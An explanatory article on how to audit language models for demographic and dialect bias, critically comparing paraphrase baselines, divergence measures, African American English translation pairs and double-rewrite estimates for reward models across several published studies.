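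Because a flip rate misses changes in confidence, Yang and colleagues also compare the model's probabilities for each answer before and after an edit. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k) ÷ M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k) ÷ M(k))

P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, and M(k) is their average. JSD is 0 when the probabilities don't change and 1 when the model moves from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in another.

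Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the original triage message, 0.85 after a gender swap and 0.90 after a paraphrase. The answer never flips, but JSD is 0.021 for the swap and 0.007 for the paraphrase. Here is that vignette with three more invented ones:

| Vignette | JSD, gender swap | JSD, paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.007 | +0.014 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.007 | −0.003 |
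| 3 | 0.010 | 0.004 | +0.006 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.012 | −0.009 |
| **Average** | **0.0095** | **0.0075** | **+0.002** |

A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is about 0.005 here. The result, 0.4, is far too small to suggest that gender mattered more than wording. Pairing helps because some vignettes, however worded, leave a model's answer uncertain, and subtracting one JSD from the other removes much of that variation.

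Yang and colleagues checked that the method can detect a strong effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking two Llama models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, far above the paraphrase baseline. In simulations, JSD also detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed.

### MedPerturb and its rewrites

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models and 36 medical students reacted to rewritten patient messages. Its tests of gender and style used 100 texts. Half were synthetic cancer records with a question from the patient, and half were health questions from Reddit. Llama 3 8B rewrote each text in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, or adding "colorful" language with exclamations and words like "really".

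The models and students decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as a test or a referral. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than they influenced the students.

The paper states that the rewrites don't alter the clinical content, but it supports this only with averages of measures such as word count, reading level and sentiment. It doesn't report having people or a model check whether each gender or style rewrite kept the original's meaning. The style rewrites were on average 45% to 62% longer than the originals, so some may have changed the meaning.

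One of the paper's examples shows content drift. A woman having chemotherapy writes that she feels lightheaded and almost passed out when she got up, and asks what she can do to feel better. In the uncertain version, she also suggests low blood pressure as a possible cause and asks whether drinking water might help. In the expressive version, she adds "should I be heading to the emergency room, pronto?" A model that then recommends a visit may be responding to the added question rather than to the change in tone.

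The students seem to have reacted to the expressive rewrites too. On whether the patient should manage at home, the students' majority answer matched the models' for 38% of the original cancer messages and 94% of the expressive versions. Three of the four models almost never recommended managing at home, so the students must have recommended it for roughly 60% of the originals but very few of the expressive versions. Different students read different versions, but such a large shift suggests that the rewrites made the cases look more urgent.

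The paper's appendix also reports that between 11% and 21% of a model's answers changed when the researchers asked all three questions together instead of separately, even at temperature 0.

### Five significant tests out of 120

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and compared each rewrite with a matched paraphrase. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of rewrite, three questions, five measures of change and two models. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for expressive language on the 8B model.

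The five results cover only two effects. Three measures detected an effect on managing at home, and two detected an effect on visits. For managing at home, the expressive rewrites flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. Some of that difference could come from content drift, such as the added question about the emergency room, and a paraphrase baseline can't rule this out.

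Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect on either model, even compared with the fixed sentence. For these edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases were within the matching tolerance.

Paraphrases were much harder to match to the style rewrites. In the typical uncertain or expressive version, the number of tokens changed was more than half the original's length, and most of the paraphrases for heavy rewrites fell short of their target amount of change. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the style rewrite's effect look larger by comparison. This strengthens the finding that most style effects were no larger than the baseline, but it could exaggerate the effect of expressive language on the 8B model. The exaggeration is probably small, because half of the expressive versions had a paraphrase that reached at least 97% of its target.

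Rerunning the same prompt would have been a weaker control. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and found that the rewrites changed answers more than reruns did in 14 of 24 combinations of rewrite, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

The original study included GPT-4 and a medical model as well as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In August 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues' project website still summarised the original findings and had no reply to the reanalysis.

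### Race and pain treatment

Q-Pain, a dataset that Logé and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether a patient's race and gender affect a model's decisions about pain treatment. Yang and colleagues repeated its experiment on GPT-2 Large, using 50 vignettes and all 28 pairings of eight groups. The probability of denying treatment differed significantly in five pairings, compared with seven in the original study. Asian men fared worst in both analyses. For four of the five pairings, paraphrasing the vignette also changed the probability significantly.

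That overlap is weak evidence against racial bias, because race and wording can both have real effects. A second analysis compared them more directly. It used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and measured how vignettes about Black and Asian men differed from an altered version of the White man's vignette:

| Patient in GPT-2's vignette | Compared with the paraphrase | Compared with the fixed sentence |
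|---|---|---|
| Black man | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| Asian man | −0.004 | −0.087 |

A negative number means GPT-2 was less likely to offer treatment. The disadvantage for Asian men was significant against the fixed sentence but vanished against the paraphrase, because these two baselines changed GPT-2's answers about the White man by different amounts. The gap between Black and Asian men is 0.121 in both columns, so it doesn't depend on the baseline. The repeat of the original experiment also found a significant difference between these two groups. The patients' names may explain some of this difference, but the paraphrase baseline is a poor reason to dismiss it.

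GPT-2 is obsolete, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of race in two newer Qwen3 models. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on the Q-Pain cases and six vignettes of their own. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

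Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence, checking whether the data could rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. For 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, they ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. This is much better evidence of equal treatment than a non-significant result. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and the part of the study with four open-weight models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

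They used reruns of the models as a baseline instead of paraphrases, although their paper appeared six months after Yang and colleagues'. The weaker control matters less here because a paraphrase baseline mainly helps explain an apparent effect, and they found hardly any effect.

### DiscrimEval and the direction of change

DiscrimEval (Tamkin et al., 2023) tests for discrimination using yes/no decisions about people. The original study tested Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 70 scenarios, comparing a 60-year-old White man with 14 profiles that differed in gender, race or age.

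Some raw effects were large. Describing the person as Black raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which would move a 50% probability to 73%. Yet none of the 14 contrasts changed either model's answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did. Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the original result, since the models were different.

The tests behind this result measured only how much the answers changed, not in which direction. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% in each of ten scenarios. Changing the person's race raises it to 73% in all ten, while paraphrasing raises it to 73% in five and lowers it to 27% in the other five. The average JSD is identical, but only the change of race produces a consistent preference.

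For DiscrimEval, the paper gives the average shift in each direction for the demographic profiles but not for the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues also recorded the log-odds after paraphrasing, so they could compare the directional shifts. Without that comparison, the result shows only that demographic changes and paraphrases moved the answers by similar amounts. A consistent preference for some groups could still produce that result.

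Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show how badly a flip rate can miss such a preference. If a model answers "yes" with probability p₀ for a man and p₁ for a woman, then

expected flip rate = average flip rate between identical reruns + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose the model recommends a visit in 50% of runs for the man and 60% for the woman. Two identical runs then disagree 50% of the time for the man and 48% for the woman, an average of 49%. Swapping the gender changes the answer 50% of the time, so a ten-point gap in treatment raises the flip rate by only one point. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the flips favour one group. In the triage audit described earlier, counting the flips in each direction showed that DeepSeek tended to underrate women's cases.

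Rewording can also affect some groups more than others. MIT News reported on a study whose senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, also worked on MedPerturb. In the study, non-clinical changes to patients' messages altered models' recommendations more often for women than for men, and models wrongly advised a larger share of women not to seek care. Averaging a paraphrase baseline over men and women would hide that difference.

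### A gender effect in biographies

Yang and colleagues did find a consistent effect of gender when they tested the direction of the changes. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, half of them about women, and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, while changing one from female to male raised them. The result could not plausibly be due to chance, and it held against both baselines.

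The gender swap flipped the answer for only about 30 more biographies than the paraphrase did, a difference of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, so an evaluator who looked only at flips might reasonably have called the models unbiased. The models were usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 didn't change the answer.

Sample size also affects whether a test detects an effect. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flips were no longer significant, although JSD and the directional test still detected the effect. The MedPerturb reanalysis had only 100 vignettes, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

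Suppose that, across 100 vignettes, a gender swap and a paraphrase each flip about 10% of answers, independently of each other. With the paper's correction for 12 tests, the swap would have to flip roughly 11 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase for the difference to be significant. JSD can detect smaller effects, but a model's answers could still depend somewhat more on gender than on wording without any of the tests showing a significant difference.

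### When the paraphrases drift

A paraphrase baseline measures the effect of rewording only if the paraphrases keep the original meaning. Yang and colleagues report how closely their paraphrases matched the targeted edits in length, but don't report checking whether the meaning stayed the same. In one of their examples it changed when GPT-5.2 expanded a few sentences into a long paragraph to match the length of the expressive version of the message about sneezing. The paraphrase added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asked whether the patient should consider the problem urgent.

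Paraphrases that drift in meaning make the baseline too high. Suppose a model changes its answer on 10% of sound paraphrases and 60% of faulty ones, and 5% of the paraphrases are faulty. The baseline is then 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%. A gender swap that changes 12% of answers would appear to have no special effect because it falls below this baseline, even though it changes more answers than a sound paraphrase does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that drift makes their test conservative. The problem is probably smaller for their gender results, where most paraphrases changed only a few words.

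Drift in the targeted rewrites has the opposite effect, making a bias look larger. The comparison with paraphrases shows that most of the changes were no larger than those from other edits of similar length, which suggests sensitivity to wording. It doesn't show that content drift caused the original MedPerturb findings.

A model that gives a woman worse advice than a man with the same symptoms can still harm her, even if a synonym might also have changed the advice. But the remedy may depend on the cause. If the model reacts to almost any edit, the developer should make it more stable in general, whereas a consistent disadvantage for women requires a correction aimed at gender.

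### Names, authority and framing in ICE-Guard

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, control for ordinary variation in a simpler way. Their framework, ICE-Guard, tests whether a model's decision stays the same after a supposedly irrelevant change to a short case. It has 3,000 cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and healthcare. Some swaps change a name, such as "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". Others change the authority behind a claim, or reframe a 95% survival rate as a 5% death rate. Basu and Chakraborty curated the lists of swaps by hand, which leaves less room for accidental changes than rewriting the whole text with a model.

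Eleven models gave these average flip rates:

| Type of swap | All ten fields | Finance | Other nine fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 2.2% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Authority | 5.8% | 22.6% | 3.9% |
| Framing | 5.0% | 20.4% | 3.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". The output flipped in about 5% of these pairs. They conclude that authority and framing are bigger problems than demographic bias, and that safeguards against it are broadly effective.

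The control pairs support a narrower conclusion, that most of the evidence for authority and framing bias comes from finance. Outside finance, the average for every type of swap is below 5%. Some of the flips in finance may also be reasonable. For example, one case replaces a recommendation from JP Morgan's top analyst with one from a retail investor's blog, which an investor could sensibly trust less.

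A single baseline for 11 models is also too crude. GLM-5 flipped on only 1.1% of swaps, so its ordinary variation is probably well below 5%. A demographic flip rate of 3% could be a real effect in a model this stable but noise in a less stable one. Yang and colleagues avoid this by comparing each model with its own answers to paraphrases of the same items.

Basu and Chakraborty describe a second control that is closer to this comparison. For each case, they replace random words in the same part of the text 20 times and count a "win" if the targeted swap flips the answer more often than the random replacements do on average. They treat a win rate above 55% as evidence of a systematic effect. But under the published formula, a case can win only if its answer flipped, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. Even for authority in finance, where the flip rate is 22.6%, the win rate could never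 reach 55%. The published results give flip rates but no win rates, so this control doesn't support the findings. Random replacements can also garble a sentence, which would make them a poor stand-in for harmless rewording.

A better control for a name swap is a second name from the same group. Young and Matthews's triage audit included a version that replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name from their list for Black women. This edit is as short as a swap across groups and leaves the medical facts unchanged, so the flips it causes show how much the model reacts to a new name when race and gender stay the same.

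## How is content held fixed when the attribute tested is a dialect?

An auditor can test for racial bias by swapping one name for another, but changing the dialect of a message can mean rewriting most of it. African American English (AAE), which has over 30 million speakers, differs from standard American English in grammar, vocabulary and often spelling. Any rewritten phrase can change the content.

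A translator can also get the dialect wrong. If it leaves out most features of AAE, the test hardly changes the attribute, and an unfair model looks fair. If it caricatures the dialect with slang and spellings that few people use, a model may fail on text that would puzzle AAE speakers too.

### Why "be" doesn't mean "is"

Some AAE forms have no one-word equivalent in standard English. The habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly:

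| AAE | Meaning | Word-for-word version |
|---|---|---|
| He sweating heavy. | He is sweating heavily now. | He is sweating heavily. |
| He be sweating heavy. | He often sweats heavily. | He is sweating heavily. |

Replacing "be" with "is" turns a recurring complaint into a current symptom, so the triage message could seem to describe a possible heart attack instead of a long-standing problem.

The same mistake can happen in the other direction. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave a model 11 grammar rules for translating questions into African American English (AAE). Their example for the habitual "be" changes "he is in his house" to "he be in his house", which turns a statement about where he is now into one about where he usually is.

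Context sometimes preserves meaning that a change of dialect would otherwise lose. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) pair "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" with a version that begins "I am so happy when". The meaning changes little because "when" already shows that the happiness recurs.

### Four ways to make pairs

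| Method | Starting text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grammar rules | Standard English | Stilted text that lacks much of the dialect |
| Translation by a model | Standard English | Standardised or caricatured AAE, or changed content |
| Rewriting by native speakers | Standard English | Added explanations and other personal touches |
| Translation of authentic AAE | AAE | Changed content in the standard version |

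VALUE, a benchmark from 2022, used fixed rules to translate text into the dialect. In *AAVENUE*, Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues (2024) replaced the rules with GPT-4o mini, which translated 1,000 items from each of five language tasks after seeing a few examples. Ten fluent speakers from New York rated how well the translations reflected the dialect, and the task averages ranged from 7.02 to 7.27 out of 10. The speakers were not asked whether the translations kept the original meaning.

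That omission makes the results hard to interpret. On four of the tasks, the accuracy of the five tested models fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. On the fifth, which requires combining facts from several sentences, it fell by 12.5 to 16.2 points. The models may be worse at processing AAE in such passages, or GPT-4o mini may have dropped facts needed to answer the questions.

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 programming, maths, logic and planning questions. The speakers had to keep all numbers, units, names and equations but could add fillers. A second speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that the essential information was intact. GPT-4o then judged each pair of original and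 rewrite three times, and a person rechecked any pair it rejected all three times. Faulty rewrites went back to the speakers until everything passed.

Some rewrites still changed more than the dialect. One programming question gives example inputs with their correct outputs, and the AAE version adds an explanation: "That's gon' give you False cuz ain't none of 'em numbers close enough". This could make the question easier. The same rewrite also leaves out "be" when it says that the function name "gotta python_function", which could make the question harder.

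Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%, but results from the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, suggest that lost content was not the main reason. On the planning questions, o1 solved 94.2% of the originals and 92.5% of the AAE versions, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Unless o1 guessed or remembered the answers, at least 92.5% of those rewrites still contained what a model needed to solve them.

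Lin and colleagues also used fixed rules to add AAE features to the original questions. For four of the five models they tested this way, even the heaviest use of the rules lowered accuracy much less than the human rewrites did. They conclude that rules miss the phrasing and conversational habits of real AAE. But the human rewrites also contain fillers, explanations and typing errors, so some of the extra difficulty may not come from dialect.

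### Matched and unmatched texts

Hofmann and colleagues started from authentic AAE. They showed 12 versions of five language models a tweet and measured how likely each model was to describe its writer with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". In the matched setting, they used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard translations, and calculated for each adjective

association = average over pairs of log(probability after AAE ÷ probability after standard English)

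If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the AAE tweet and 0.01 after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE.

The unmatched setting compares 2,000 AAE tweets with 2,000 unrelated tweets in standard English. The topics differ as well as the dialect, so this is a poor test of grammar alone. But an employer who screens applicants' social media posts would also be comparing texts on different topics, so the unmatched setting may give a better idea of the harm in practice.

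The adjectives the models associated with AAE were more negative than those people had associated with African Americans in any of the comparison surveys, the oldest of which dates from 1933. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers.

Some of the matched pairs differed in more than dialect. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes an example in which "I'm finna go to sleep", which means "I'm about to go to sleep", became "I am finally going to sleep". In another tweet, the translator replaced a word that can be a racial slur with "guy". A model that judged the original writer to be ruder could have been responding to that word rather than to the dialect.

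Such faults probably don't explain the main result. Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight AAE features separately, including "finna" and the habitual "be", and each one evoked the stereotypes. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to any dialect or any departure from standard English.

Matched and unmatched texts gave mostly similar results. The adjective scores from the two settings correlated at 0.83 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa and 0.70 for T5, but only 0.19 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 associated AAE with words like "musical" only in the matched setting, so the choice of texts affected which stereotypes the researchers found for that model.

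### Translating the questions back

Zhou, Wan and colleagues checked 100 of their AAE questions by back-translation. GPT-4 Turbo translated them back into standard English, then GPT-4 Turbo and two people judged whether each result differed in meaning from the original. On average, the three judges saw no difference in 93.7% of cases, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.58).

If the remaining 6.3% is the true fault rate, drift can lower accuracy by at most 6.3 percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy on social science questions fell by 14.2 points, so drift would account for less than half of the drop. On a separate set of logic questions, its accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, which a few faulty translations could explain entirely.

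In one published example, the original question is which statement about a remote procedure call, a way for one program to run code on another computer, "is true". The AAE version has "hold weight" instead, and translating that back gives "is significant". Comparing the original with the back-translation reveals a change in meaning, but not which translation caused it. "Hold weight" could still mean "be valid", so the AAE version may be closer to the original than the back-translation is.

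The final version partly reversed other changes. One answer option originally said that the call "cannot" pass a certain kind of parameter. The AAE version says it "won't", which describes what the call does rather than what it can do, but the final version says it "won't be able to". Someone comparing only the first and final versions would hardly notice the change in the AAE version, which is the one the tested models read.

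### How REAL-AAE was built and checked

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduces REAL-AAE, a collection of 17,479 authentic tweets in African American English (AAE), each at least ten words long and paired with two translations. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English, then translated that version back into AAE. The researchers excluded 16 of the original 17,495 tweets, mostly because Gemini's safety filter blocked the translation.

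The first check compares each original tweet with its back-translated version. The average BERTScore is 0.95, but texts with opposite meanings can also score that high. More importantly, the check leaves out the standard version, which is the text the tested models have to compare with the original.

Three native speakers on the research team checked for changes in meaning. They read 2,000 examples and decided whether the standard version had the same meaning as the tweet, partly the same meaning or a changed meaning. The paper reports 91.3% "semantic agreement", which is the share of examples on which all three raters chose the same option, so it includes examples that all three rated "partly the same".

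The paper doesn't give the share of examples that the raters judged equivalent. They disagreed on 8.7% of the 2,000 examples, or about 174, and at least one rater must have seen some change in each of those, so all three judged at most 91.3% of the examples equivalent. The reported AC1 of 0.86 can't be used to narrow this down, because it is below 0.87, the lowest value the standard formula gives for 91.3% three-way agreement on three options.

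An automatic sentiment classifier also gave the tweet and its standard version different labels in 18.6% of cases. In those cases, the standard version received the more positive label about twice as often as the more negative one (2,154 against 1,091). The classifier may be biased against AAE, or Gemini may have softened the tweets. In one published example, "bull ish" became "nonsense".

### A measure that tries to exclude drift

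The researchers asked six models to label each text as positive, negative or neutral. Their basic measure, Dialect Group Invariance (DGI), is the share of tweets for which a model gives the AAE original and the standard version the same label. Because drift can also change the label, they propose a conditional version, cDGI:

cDGI = P(AAE label = standard label | AAE label = back-translated label)

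This is the agreement between the original and the standard version, counted only where the model's label survives the translation back into AAE. The researchers also require that most of the native speakers judged the back-translated text to be natural AAE. Suppose that ten invented tweets meet this requirement:

| Tweet | AAE original | Standard | Back-translated | Counts towards cDGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
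| 1 | negative | negative | negative | yes |
| 2 | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| 3 | negative | neutral | negative | yes |
| 4 | neutral | neutral | neutral | yes |
| 5 | positive | neutral | neutral | no |
| 6 | negative | negative | neutral | no |
| 7 | neutral | positive | neutral | yes |
| 8 | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| 9 | negative | neutral | positive | no |
| 10 | negative | negative | negative | yes |

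The original and standard labels match for six of the ten tweets, so DGI is 0.60. Seven tweets keep their label after back-translation. The original and standard labels match for five of those seven, so cDGI is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71.

These are the published results, with 1 meaning that the dialect never changed the label:

| Model | DGI | cDGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.849 | 0.866 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.814 | 0.827 |
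| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.491 | 0.583 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.468 | 0.525 |

The researchers conclude that drift explains little of the disagreement, because 82% to 95% of it remains after conditioning. For four of the models, the increase is within the margin of error of about 0.03.

### What the condition misses

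The condition doesn't exclude translation errors that are reversed in the back-translation. Suppose Gemini translates "He be sweating heavy" as "He is sweating heavily" and then back as "He be sweating heavy". The two AAE versions are identical, so the pair normally counts towards cDGI. If the model labels the standard version differently, that difference is counted as an effect of dialect, although the meaning changed too.

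The condition can also exclude cases where the model is sensitive to dialect. If the back-translation contains fewer AAE features than the original, a prejudiced model might label the original negative and both translations neutral. cDGI then excludes the tweet, even though the model may have reacted to the dialect features being tested. Requiring natural AAE helps only partly, because a text can be natural AAE and still contain few of these features.

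The condition doesn't remove random variation either. A model that picked one of three labels at random for every text would give the two AAE versions the same label a third of the time. The standard version would match their label in a third of those cases, so the model would have a cDGI of 0.33 even though it doesn't react to dialect.

Random or wording-related changes matter most for the two lowest-scoring models. The back-translated tweet is a paraphrase in the same dialect, so it can serve as a baseline, much like a second name from the same group. The paper doesn't report how often the two AAE versions got different labels, but its other figures allow an estimate. Dividing the share of tweets with the same label in all three versions by the cDGI calculated without the naturalness requirement gives the share with the same label in both AAE versions, assuming the two figures cover comparable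 tweets.

| Model | Label changes in standard version | Label changes in second AAE version (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Mistral | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3 | 22.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.9% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2% | 50.4% |

Switching to standard English changed the first four models' labels two to seven times as often as rewording within AAE did. This is good evidence that these models are sensitive to the switch, though the standard version may also differ from the original in more words. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama changed their labels about equally often in both cases, so their low scores mostly reflect general instability. That instability could still hide a consistent preference for one dialect, as with flip rates for gender.

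The native speakers had already compared 2,000 tweets with their standard versions, so the researchers could have excluded drift more directly by calculating agreement only for the pairs that all three speakers rated "same meaning". This would also catch errors that cancel out when the text is converted back, and it wouldn't depend on the tested model's own answers.

### Spelling and sentence breaks

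The paper's title refers to another test, in which models chose between an AAE and a standard continuation of a tweet. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation only 40.1% of the time. When the researchers divided the tweets at a different point, the figure rose to 60.1%. They explain that the two versions of a tweet don't always divide at matching places, so models avoid the continuation from the other version because it can repeat or omit words.

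They therefore rely more on the probabilities that the models assign to each continuation, which favoured standard English overall wherever they split the tweets. But Gemini also corrected spelling and capitals. One original continuation begins "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute", and its translation corrects all of these irregularities. A model could assign the standard version a higher probability because of these corrections rather than the change of dialect. The translators of Hofmann and colleagues' matched tweets avoided part of this problem by keeping typing errors such as "testtomorrow" in the standard version.

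## Can the analysis correct for imperfect rewrites?

If a model corrects the spelling of every text it rewrites, the rewrite looks better than the original for reasons unrelated to the target attribute. Discarding every such pair might leave the evaluator with few. The evaluator can instead rewrite both texts, so that the corrections affect both sides of the comparison.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to study reward models. A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is, and developers use these scores to train other language models. RATE estimates how much one attribute of a response, such as its length or positive sentiment, changes the score.

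### Rewriting twice

The naive way to measure the effect of sentiment on reward is to subtract the average reward of negative responses from that of positive ones. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of typos. Rewriting allows a comparison between versions of the same response. Let R(y) be the reward for a response y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that has an attribute such as positive sentiment (w = 1) or lacks it (w = 0).

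| Original | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) |
| Lacks the attribute | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The single-rewrite method compares the original's score with its rewrite's score. The double-rewrite method has the model change the attribute back, then compares the scores of the two rewrites. In both cases, the evaluator averages the differences over all responses.

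In one of the paper's examples, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The original review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite starts with "It" again, has no typos and also scores −5.6.

- Single rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
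- Double rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The single-rewrite estimate wrongly indicates that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is correct because neither of the texts it compares has typos.

The paraphrase baseline of Yang and colleagues measures how much ordinary rewording changes the answers, whereas double rewriting tries to keep that change out of the comparison. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) use a single rewrite to estimate effects such as whether an angrier post would change readers' judgements. They acknowledge that the rewrite may change more than anger and advise users to check it. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) find that naive estimates are badly biased and propose a statistical adjustment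 called covariate residualization.

### When the errors don't cancel

Double rewriting relies on two assumptions:

1. The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
2. The off-target changes add to the effect of the target attribute without interacting with it. Fixing the typos raises the reward by the same amount whether or not the review starts with a vowel.

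Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the sample grows. They present the proof as evidence that the method can work, not that real rewrites satisfy the assumptions.

The first assumption fails if the rewriting model deletes information in only one direction. Suppose a tested model rates a patient's urgency at 6 if the message mentions sweating and 4 if it doesn't, and ignores gender. The rewriting model drops the sweating whenever it turns a man into a woman, but never when it does the reverse:

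| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect of "woman" | Double-rewrite effect of "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, sweating: 6 | Woman, no sweating: 4 | Man, no sweating: 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Woman, sweating: 6 | Man, sweating: 6 | Woman, no sweating: 4 | 0 | −2 |

Double rewriting gives the right answer for originals about men because the second rewrite can't restore the lost symptom, so neither version has it. For originals about women, the symptom disappears only in the second rewrite, so the model seems to take women less seriously. With equal numbers of men and women, both methods give an average effect of −1 when the true effect is 0.

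An auditor could look for this by calculating the effect separately for originals about men and about women, as Reber and colleagues do for responses with and without an attribute. But a difference is only a warning sign, because the true effect can also differ between the two groups.

The formal version of the first assumption also requires that a single rewrite remove the original's off-target features. Typos meet this condition, because a corrected text has none left. The condition fails if the model adds ten words every time it rewrites a text, because the second rewrite is then longer than the first.

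The second assumption fails if the tested model is biased against women only when messages are written in certain styles. Suppose it rates informal messages from women two points less urgent than the same messages from men, but treats formal messages equally. If the rewriting model makes every message formal, double rewriting compares two formal messages and finds no bias, even though women who write informally would still get worse advice. The method estimates the effect of gender in the rewriting model's style, which may differ from its effect in the messages patients send.

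### Three rewritten responses

Reber and colleagues publish random samples of their rewrites with the rewards. Three of the sentiment rewrites show how differently the second rewrite can behave. The last two columns give the estimated effect of positive sentiment on the reward:

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user means by "task rabbit" (labelled negative) | Explains what Task Rabbit is | Explains what Task Rabbit is | +0.031 | +0.014 |
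| Lists what a degree "is able to" do (positive) | Lists what it is "unable to" do | Lists what it prepares students for | +0.068 | +0.070 |
| Calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of seafood soup (labelled negative) | Calls it a "wonderful example" | Calls it a "disappointing example" | +0.002 | +0.052 |

Double rewriting helps in the first case. The rewriting model seriously changed the content by replacing a question with an answer, but the second rewrite is also an answer.

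In the second case, making the text negative also made its claims false, and changing it back made them true again. Only the negative version contains the false claims, so the estimate includes any penalty the reward model gives for them, and the second rewrite can't cancel it.

The original in the third case is labelled negative but isn't really negative. The single rewrite compares two favourable descriptions, while the double rewrite compares praise with criticism, so the estimate grows from almost nothing to 0.052. Double rewriting can therefore change the strength of the contrast as well as remove errors.

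Some texts can't sensibly have the target attribute. For example, a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size became, after two rewrites, a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues inspected samples for such cases and used only datasets where the attribute made sense throughout.

### Tests with a known answer

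To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to the film reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. The true effect of the first letter should be close to zero, however many typos they added. As the share of misspelt words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards.

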